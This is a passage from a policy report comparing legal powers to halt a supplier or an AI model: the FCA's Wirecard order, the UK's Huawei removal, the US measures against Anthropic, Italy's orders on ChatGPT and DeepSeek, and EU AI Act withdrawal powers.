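The FCA stopped Wirecard with one order, but each company that relied on Wirecard then needed a working alternative. In its statement about the order, the FCA told firms that outsourced to Wirecard to discuss their contingency plans with their supervisors, but by then it was too late to make such plans. The cryptocurrency card companies linked their return to the end of the ban in their announcements, which suggests that they either had no second card issuer or could not switch to one over a weekend.

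The FCA maintained afterwards that it had taken the right steps. This is reasonable, because on the Friday it could not be sure that the money was safe, and a few days without access were better than losing the money for good. But the people harmed by the stop were often those with the least savings to fall back on. With more time, the FCA could have reduced the harm by arranging emergency payments beforehand.

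A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an AI model that was sending customers' money to the wrong accounts. Stopping the model at once might be worth several days of disruption, because the bank might never recover the money. The case for an immediate stop would be weaker if the model was giving customers poor advice, since the bank could first have staff check the advice. The restrictions of 19 June were a similar intermediate step, because they limited what Wirecard could do with customers' money but still let customers use it.

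The FCA could stop Wirecard directly because Wirecard held a UK authorisation. An AI developer normally has no such authorisation, so under ordinary powers the regulators would have to send requirements to the banks that use its model. This takes more work but lets the regulators fit the requirements to each bank. A bank with a tested fallback could stop using the model the same day, while one without a fallback could first stop using it for the riskiest tasks. In June 2020, the single order to Wirecard cut off all its client companies at once, whether or not they were ready.

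Wirecard's UK business later closed in a more orderly way. It announced on 28 August 2020 that it would wind down, and the FCA told customers that their cards should continue to work while other providers took over their accounts (*Wirecard has announced that it is winding-down its business*, 2020).

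## Orders to customers to drop a supplier, from Huawei to Anthropic

Two governments have recently ordered customers outside finance to drop a supplier, much as Article 42 lets supervisors order banks to do. In October 2022 the UK required 35 telecoms operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei by the end of 2027. In February 2026 US President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the models of Anthropic, an American AI developer, and several agencies blocked them the same day.

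Much of this difference comes from the products. An agency can block an online model in minutes, whereas a mobile operator has to send engineers to its masts. But the two orders also had different legal bases, and US courts have struck down most of the American order.

### The UK power over telecoms suppliers

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* added the UK power to the Communications Act 2003. Under section 105Z1, the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) can give a "designated vendor direction" to a public communications provider, such as a mobile or broadband operator. The direction restricts how the provider uses the products of a supplier that the minister has designated.

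The minister must judge that the direction is necessary for national security, and the restrictions must also be proportionate, according to the law firm Wiggin. The supplier need not have broken any rule. Unlike designation under DORA, designation here serves only to restrict the supplier.

Before acting, the minister has to consult the operators and the supplier. The UK government did so for four weeks from February 2022. On 13 October it issued the *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, which covers Huawei's UK company and its affiliates, and sent directions to the 35 operators. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*, each direction contains 12 requirements. These apply to the operators, and Huawei can still sell to anyone else. An operator that disobeys risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover.

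The government had decided more than two years earlier to remove Huawei. In January 2020 it planned to let the company keep a limited role in 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. That May, US sanctions restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident in the security of Huawei's future equipment. In July the government announced that Huawei would be removed completely from the 5G networks. Huawei denied that it was a security threat and blamed US trade policy.

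### Why operators got years to remove Huawei

The final direction set separate deadlines for different parts of the network, which Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, summarises.

| Part of the network | Requirement | Deadline | Days after the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G, new equipment | Install nothing from Huawei | Immediately | 0 |
| Sites significant to national security | Remove Huawei equipment | 28 January 2023 | 107 |
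| Full-fibre broadband access | Limit Huawei to 35% | 31 October 2023 | 383 |
| Network core | Remove Huawei equipment | 31 December 2023 | 444 |
| All remaining 5G equipment | Remove Huawei equipment | End of 2027 | 1,905 |

The order of the deadlines roughly follows the harm an attacker could do. The core handles users' identities and directs traffic for the whole network, so a compromised core is far more serious than a compromised mast. Operators also had to stop installing Huawei equipment affected by the US sanctions in their full-fibre networks, but could keep what they already had, up to the 35% limit.

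The government extended two of these deadlines after the consultation. It had first wanted Huawei out of the core by 28 January 2023, but gave operators another 11 months, and it also gave them more time to reach the 35% limit. The pandemic and equipment shortages had slowed the work, and the government did not want to cause outages by insisting on the original dates. It kept the final deadline of 2027.

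Removal on this scale is slow because operators have to replace physical equipment while customers keep using the network. Much of the early 5G equipment worked with older 4G equipment from the same supplier, so operators often had to replace both. Ericsson and Nokia, the main alternatives, could not serve every operator at once. In July 2020 Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told the House of Commons that a shorter timetable would increase the risk of disrupting mobile networks. He put the cost of that year's restrictions at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years. Computer Weekly's *New consultation on legal direction to restrict use of Huawei* noted that the government had acknowledged the high cost to mobile operators in particular.

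The government could also tolerate a long timetable because it feared that Huawei's equipment might fail or let an attacker in later. Each removal made that less likely, and an operator could start with the most sensitive sites. If a fault had already been corrupting calls or payments, the government would have needed to order a much faster removal, even if that caused some outages.

SCL's *UK government consults on legal direction to restrict Huawei* (2022) reported that operators had been removing Huawei from their 5G networks since the July 2020 announcement, 16 months before Parliament passed the Act that made it possible to compel them. They had also been told not to install new Huawei 5G equipment after September 2021. The "immediate" ban of October 2022 therefore changed little in practice, and the 107 days allowed for sensitive sites followed more than two years' warning.

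By December 2026 every interim deadline had passed, and operators had about 13 months left to remove Huawei equipment from the rest of their 5G networks. The government has directed Ofcom, the communications regulator, to collect the information needed to check compliance. BT reportedly missed the extended deadline for removing Huawei from its core network, though only a small share of its core traffic still depended on Huawei by then. The last part of a removal can be difficult even for a large operator with years of warning.

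### A wider UK power on the way

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would give ministers new powers across several industries that the telecoms power does not cover. It would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the UK's cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy, water, transport and health, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT.

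The Bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations when national security requires it. A direction could probably require an organisation to disconnect or stop using a particular product if no less drastic step would deal with the threat. The minister would not need to show that the organisation had broken a rule.

This would help only indirectly with a dangerous AI model at a bank. The 2018 Regulations leave banks to the financial regulators, so a minister could not use the Bill to order a bank to drop a model. But the Regulations cover larger cloud companies, and a minister might be able to direct one to stop hosting the model. The minister would need a national security reason, which fits a model that helps attackers break into power stations much better than one that gives bad financial advice.

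The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). In a Commons debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. The Bill reached the House of Lords on 25 June and was due to start committee stage there on 1 September. Compliance Hub, a site on compliance rules, expected it to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until about 2028, because much of the detail depends on later regulations.

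### What the US government ordered

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. From autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

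This account of what followed relies mainly on the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The government then took four measures.

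| Measure | Who had to act | Time allowed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's social media post, 27 February | All federal agencies | None for most; six months for agencies such as the Defense Department | District court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company doing business with the military, which had to end all commercial activity with Anthropic | None | District court struck it down |
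| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | The Defense Department and suppliers to its national security systems | 180 days to remove existing products | District court struck it down |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 3 March | The Defense Department and its contractors | 180 days to remove existing products | Appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

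Civilian agencies acted quickly. On Friday 27 February, the General Services Administration announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. By the end of the following week, Treasury staff could no longer use the models. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that relied on Claude. On 2 March, the health department told staff to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, work that would have been more useful before the order.

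The Defense Department gave itself longer to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March its chief information officer ordered their removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, which would have been early September. Hegseth had also said that Anthropic would keep supplying its services for up to six months to allow a smooth transition. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition if the department preferred another supplier.

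The measures were less clear to companies that worked for the government. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that contracts had ended and workflows had been "thrown into disarray". Some contractors did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

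### The reasons each side gave

The government argued that the military cannot let a supplier decide how it fights. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press during the negotiations. The department later put more weight on the argument that Anthropic might alter a future version of Claude to reflect its own moral views without telling anyone.

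Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. It accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It said it had no way to enter, change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems, and that it had not objected to the operation in question. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

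The dispute was partly about control of the model, which neither the department nor Anthropic fully has. Anthropic cannot reach a deployed copy, but it decides how to train the next version. The department tests each version before using it, though no test can reveal everything about a large model. The two courts could therefore accept much the same technical facts and still disagree about the risk.

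### Why the courts reached different results

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures then before her, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings users cannot inspect. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, had given the company no hearing beforehand, and had not shown that it considered less intrusive measures. Nothing in section 3252 allowed Hegseth to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

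Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. It did not require anyone to buy Claude.

The challenge under the 2018 Act went to a different court, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

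Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended, and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's control over training was enough to create that risk because the department will need new versions of Claude. The majority also thought that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act concerns deceptive and subversive acts, and that a supplier openly enforcing its terms commits neither.

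The judges also differed over procedure. Lin saw no urgency that justified skipping a hearing. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a hearing afterwards, because the department had sent its supporting material on 19 March and rejected Anthropic's objections on 3 June, 91 days after Anthropic received the first notice. The majority also allowed Hegseth to choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. A European supervisor could not rely on similar reasoning under Article 42, which requires it to warn the bank and to use an order only as a last resort.

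On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

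For now, the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands. Civilian agencies may use Claude again, and defence contractors may use it for work outside their defence contracts. Claude is still barred from the Defense Department's own systems and, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, contractors may not use it on defence contracts.

### How the two orders compare

| | Huawei | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
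| Reason for the order | Equipment might be insecure or let an attacker in | Developer might limit or alter a model that the military relied on |
| Warning | Announcement in July 2020, consultation in February 2022, order in October 2022 | Months of negotiation, then a three-day ultimatum to Anthropic |
| Time for customers | 107 days to more than five years | None for most civilian agencies; about six months for the military |
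| Substitutes | Few, mainly Ericsson and Nokia | Several competing models, but secure systems need approved ones |
| Stated danger | To the country, through its networks | To the customer's own operations |

The Anthropic case shows that customers can stop using an AI model within hours if they use it mainly as a tool for staff. It is weaker evidence about models built into essential work. The department that depended most on Claude took six months, even though Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many other suppliers. Security approval may be one reason, since Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. A bank that has to test a replacement model faces a similar delay.

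The UK gave customers much more notice than the US did, and its slower process proved easier to defend. The UK passed a law for the purpose, consulted the companies and then issued the order. The US government announced its decision on social media and wrote most of its justification afterwards, which Lin treated as evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. A supervisor that had to stop a model overnight would not have months to consult, but before announcing the order it could still write down the danger and the alternatives it had considered. That would take hours and make the order much easier to defend.

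The legal authority a government needs also depends on who the customers are. A government that tells its own agencies to stop using a product is mostly making a choice as a buyer, and it needs little legal authority. Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was an order to other people's businesses, and it failed partly because no statute supported it. An order to a bank is also an order to someone else's business. Article 42 and the UK's section 55L supply the authority that Hegseth lacked, but only for the purposes in those laws.

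Those purposes matter because a supplier may endanger people other than its customers. The telecoms operators were mostly content with Huawei, but the UK acted to protect the country as a whole, which the 2021 Act allowed because its test is national security. In the Anthropic case, the Defense Department claimed to be protecting its own operations, while Anthropic raised possible harm to outsiders, such as people under surveillance. Neither order dealt with a model that had already injured anyone. If a model was safe for the banks using it but dangerous to the public, the Huawei power would be the better precedent, but financial supervisors have no equivalent power.

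The technical evidence in Lin's ruling also helps explain why an order to customers can be necessary. Anthropic could not switch off copies of Claude already running on the Defense Department's systems, so an order to Anthropic alone would not have stopped them. Most banks access a model through its developer or a cloud company, either of which can cut off access. But if a bank runs its own copy, only the bank or the company hosting that copy can shut it down.

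## Orders to the AI developer under data protection law and the AI Act

European authorities can order an AI developer to stop a service even if no financial regulator has designated the company. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has done this several times. It restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, ten days after the incident that prompted its inquiry, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, two days after first asking the companies behind it for information. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to have an AI model withdrawn from the whole EU market.

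These orders bind the developer directly, as a UK direction binds a critical provider. Data protection law applies only to the handling of personal data, but the AI Act also covers dangers to public safety, which financial supervisors have little authority to address.

### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision on the case, records that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, and soon widened the inquiry. The regulator suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not properly informed the people concerned. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false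 information about people and did nothing to check users' ages.

On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban such processing. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing their accounts and messages, so the order amounted to a ban on the service in Italy.

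The Garante's president issued the order alone. The authority's internal rules allow this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the four-member board, but the order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days, according to Sakimura's notes on the case. The board ratified it on 8 April. A critic on the mailing list of Nexa, an Italian research centre, objected that the order gave no reasons for such extreme urgency. The objection has some merit, because the bug was ten days old and most of the Garante's other concerns dated from ChatGPT's launch four months earlier.

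The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report on its response. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. The company met the board by video on 5 April and then asked the board to lift the restriction. In the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the board set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned to Italy 29 days after the order.

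OpenAI could meet the conditions this quickly because none of them required it to retrain the model. It published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for people who did not want their data used for training, and asked new users for their date of birth. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to get false statements about them corrected, or their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI answered that it was still researching how to make corrections, and offered an email address and a form for requests. A developer told to remove a dangerous ability from a model would probably need much longer.

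An individual can easily get round a block based on location, for example by using a virtual private network to appear to be in Zurich rather than Milan. It is much harder for a bank, because the developer knows who its business customers are and a supervisor could find the payments in the bank's accounts.

Banks also often use a model through an application programming interface (API), which connects it to their own software, rather than through a public chatbot. The Garante's complaints were mostly about the public chatbot, but one of the April conditions required OpenAI to explain how it processed data in all versions of the service, including the API. Companies that had built products on OpenAI's models therefore had reason to follow the case.

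### Two days to an order on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot was downloaded millions of times within days of its worldwide launch. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies that run it which personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to Security Affairs' *Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*.

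The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante considered this answer wholly insufficient. In its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it found that the companies plainly offered the service to people in Italy. It also found that their privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English, that they stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and that they had not appointed a representative in the EU.

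| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| What started the case | Bug on 20 March 2023 | Request for information on 28 January 2025 |
| Order | 30 March 2023 (day 10) | 30 January 2025 (day 2) |
| Who decided | President alone, with later ratification | Full board |
| Duration | Temporary | Definitive |
| Company's position | Blocked Italian users and negotiated | Denied that EU law applied |
| End of the restriction | After OpenAI met seven conditions, 28 April 2023 | No end date in the order |

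The Garante called the DeepSeek restriction "definitive", although it issued the order urgently and before finishing its investigation. It ruled 18 days before the companies' deadline to answer, but they had already replied that the GDPR did not apply to them, so the Garante had little reason to expect more.

On the day of the order, the Garante found that the app was no longer in the Apple and Google stores, but people who had already registered could still use the website. New registrations were difficult only because DeepSeek was limiting them during a cyberattack. Removing an app from a store can leave much of a service running, so a supervisor that wants a complete stop has to check every way users can reach it.

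Defying such an order is a crime in Italy, punishable by three months to two years in prison, and can also lead to a GDPR fine. These penalties matter more to a company with staff, assets or plans to do business in Europe. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, so it had a strong reason to comply, whereas DeepSeek's owners claimed to have no business there.

### The fine that did not survive

The Garante continued to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined the company EUR 15 million for the problems it had suspected in 2023, for failing to report the data leak to it, and for not carrying out an information campaign as instructed. It also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final GDPR enforcement decision on ChatGPT's launch.

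A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), held that the Garante was no longer the right authority to decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, and left that question unsettled.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority when its processing affects several countries. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty case a few weeks earlier but took another nine months to decide it. The court ruled that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority took over.

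The Garante had argued that the change affected only continuing breaches, and that the breaches it punished had already ended. Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to that opinion, changes of establishment matter "mainly" for continuing breaches. The court reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that an authority's jurisdiction should not depend on how it classifies the breach.

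*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap when a developer launches a new service. A developer could release a model across Europe and open an Irish office a year later, which would transfer every unfinished case to the Irish authority. That authority could still pursue the cases, but the developer would gain time and face a regulator that had not done the original investigation.

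The ruling matters less for an emergency stop than for a fine. As the court noted, Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures in its own country for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. The Garante could therefore probably repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI today, but it could not make the restriction permanent on its own. The one-stop shop does not protect a company with no establishment in the EU, such as DeepSeek at the time of its order, so such a company is legally easier to ban, although it is harder to force to comply.

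The GDPR would work well against a model that leaked one bank's customer data to another. It might also cover a model that corrupted payment records, because it requires personal data to be accurate. It would be almost no use against a model that is dangerous because it helps attackers break into banks, unless the developer also mishandled personal data.

### The Commission's power over a model

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and an AI system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a bank's loan-scoring tool. The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

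Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a model's provider, usually its developer, to comply with its legal duties or to reduce a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*).

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers dangers outside finance. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security or society as a whole that can spread at scale (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A model that could help someone build a biological weapon easily fits this definition, although it would hardly fit the purposes of DORA or the UK regime.

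The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. It can demand access to the model for that evaluation. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

It is less clear whether the Commission must find a breach before it asks for a withdrawal. Article 93 lists withdrawal as a separate measure and requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". But a recital on the Springlex site presents withdrawal as one way of enforcing a provider's obligations, which suggests that the legislators had breaches in mind. The difference may matter little in practice for the most capable models, because their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a provider that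 left a serious risk unaddressed would normally be in breach.

Article 93 sets no timetable. The same recital gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Article 18 normally requires an authority to give a company at least 10 working days to comment before it acts, but the authority can hear the company afterwards if the matter is too urgent. Once the Commission had good evidence, a request could therefore take about two weeks, or a few days in an emergency, though getting the evidence would probably take longer.

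Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of EUR 36.5 billion, the maximum is nearly EUR 1.1 billion, about six times the most that a company of the same size would pay under DORA for obstructing its Lead Overseer.

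The Commission has been able to use Articles 93 and 101 since 2 August 2026. Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish a request, so a developer could receive one and comply without the public knowing.

### Powers over AI systems

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system in its own country.

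The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, they normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, or if the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must act against the system. The national restriction can apply in the meantime, so a disagreement would delay only its extension to the rest of the EU.

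A recital reproduced by Springlex limits this procedure to "high-risk" systems, systems used for banned practices, and systems that break the Act's transparency rules. High-risk systems matter most for banks, but the requirements for them do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

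| Power | Who uses it, and against whom | Available from | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 | Commission, against the provider of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million |
| Articles 75a to 75c | AI Office, against a developer's system built on its own model | 2 August 2026 | The same, plus daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
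| Article 79, banned practices | National authority, against the company responsible | 2 August 2026 | Up to 7% of turnover or EUR 35 million |
| Article 79, high-risk systems | National authority, including financial supervisors | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices | Up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million |

The percentages and amounts are alternatives, and the higher one normally applies to a large company.

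The amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for a developer's system if it runs on the developer's own model. This would include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, order a developer to explain its system, and require it to correct a breach. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings. It can then add daily payments, which could reach EUR 5 million for the developer with a turnover of EUR 36.5 billion. The AI Office must publish its decisions that a developer has broken the rules, but it does not have to publish an Article 93 request.

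The AI Office may also be able to act faster under the amending regulation, which gives it the powers in Article 16(3) of the market surveillance regulation. These include immediate withdrawal and making a product inoperable. The amending regulation's recitals suggest that the AI Office can use these powers without following the detailed procedure for finding a breach. It would still have to notify the national authorities concerned and respect the developer's right to be heard, but the hearing could come afterwards in an emergency.

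### What financial supervisors can do under the AI Act

Article 74(6) of the AI Act makes a country's financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that banks and insurers supply or use in direct connection with financial services. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. From December 2027, a supervisor could order a bank to stop using an unlawful credit-scoring system within 15 working days, without the recommendation and 60-day notification that Article 42 of DORA requires.

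The power covers few of a bank's uses of AI. The high-risk list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. It expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud and does not mention payment processing. A bank's most important AI model could therefore fall outside Article 74.

Older systems may also be exempt. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that introduced a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to comply. The exemption will probably cover few tools built on general-purpose models, because developers often replace those models, and switching to a new one could well count as a significant change.

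One credit-scoring tool can have several supervisors. If a bank buys the tool from the developer of the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor oversees how the bank uses the tool. If the bank builds the tool itself on another company's model, the financial supervisor oversees how the bank builds and uses it, while the Commission is responsible for the model. For a large euro area bank, the ECB also supervises technology risk, but Article 74 assigns market surveillance to a national authority. In an opinion on the Act, the ECB (2026) called close coordination between the two essential.

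Article 82 could become the most useful of these powers for a model that is dangerous but lawful. It lets an authority require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people or another public interest, according to the European Commission's *Article 82* page. A supervisor could therefore act to protect loan applicants even if the danger did not threaten the bank. But like the other high-risk rules, Article 82 will have little effect until December 2027.

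### Withdrawing a model that the developer hosts

A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on computers it owns or rents, and sends customers only the results. It can therefore stop the service by refusing requests, as OpenAI did in Italy.

Under the AI Act, withdrawing an AI system means preventing further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from users or disabling it. The Act defines these terms only for AI systems, but they presumably have the same meanings for models under Article 93. The distinction comes from physical products, where stopping sales of a faulty toaster doesn't remove the ones already in people's homes.

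There is little difference between withdrawing and recalling a hosted model. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use, and a developer that keeps answering a bank's requests is still supplying the model. A developer might argue that a withdrawal only stops it from accepting new customers, but the Commission could avoid that argument by asking for a withdrawal and a recall together.

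The developer may not control every hosted copy. Cloud companies often run developers' models in their own data centres, and an Article 93 request to the developer does not bind those companies. Most contracts probably let the developer end the arrangement, but if the developer refused, the Commission would have to find another way to make the cloud company stop running the model.

A developer outside the EU might also ignore the request. For AI systems, the market surveillance regulation lets an authority have internet companies restrict access to a website if nothing else will remove a serious risk. The AI Office could use this power against a chatbot. It is less certain that the Office could block an API that gives banks access to the model alone, because the amendments extend these powers to systems and not to models.

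Withdrawal from the EU market does not require the developer to delete the model. The developer could keep selling it elsewhere and using it internally. This may not matter for a bank, but if the model could help attack the financial system, an attacker in another country could still use it.

The Commission can ask the developer to restrict a model rather than stop it completely, for instance by serving only customers who need time to replace it or by disabling its ability to act without human approval. This matters because Article 93, unlike DORA, does not guarantee customers time to carry out their exit plans.

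### Withdrawing a model that people have downloaded

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Withdrawal then means removing the files from the developer's website and asking other sites to do the same. This does not affect copies people already have. A recall would be little more than a public appeal, because the developer usually does not know who has the model and cannot disable it remotely.

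The DeepSeek case shows how much published weights can limit an order. The company had published the weights of its main models, but the Garante's order covered only the processing of data through DeepSeek's own service. An Italian firm could run a downloaded copy on its own servers without sending any data to China, which would solve one of the problems the Garante had found. Downloading can therefore be the safer option when the company causes the privacy risk, but it makes a dangerous ability in the model itself much harder to contain.

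The 2026 amendments reflect this difference in one narrow area, the new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Under a recital, providers are expected to do more monitoring if they keep "effective control" of a system through a platform or web interface. When users get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether it released the system as open source. The Commission might apply similar reasoning to a request under Article 93, since it could hardly fine a developer for not doing something impossible. It could still ask the developer to stop distributing the model, warn users and withhold updates.

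Banks that run downloaded models are easier to reach than most other users, because their supervisors know them and can inspect their systems. Article 42 of DORA would be hard to apply to a bank that runs free weights on its own computers, because there may be no provider to receive a recommendation and no contract to suspend. The supervisor would probably have to use its ordinary powers instead. The AI Act provides no comparable way to reach an anonymous attacker who has a copy, so the Commission's power over such a model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights.

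## What happens when a bank loses a provider suddenly

UK regulators can order a bank to stop using a service the same day, but the order is only safe if the bank can manage without that service. Banks often lose a provider for a few hours, and most cope. There is much less evidence about losing an important provider for weeks or months, and a suspension could last that long.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 is a well-documented case of many firms losing a provider at once. It is only a partial guide to the effects of an order to halt an AI model, because it lasted less than a day and banks use cloud platforms differently from how they use AI models.

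### The cloud outage of October 2025

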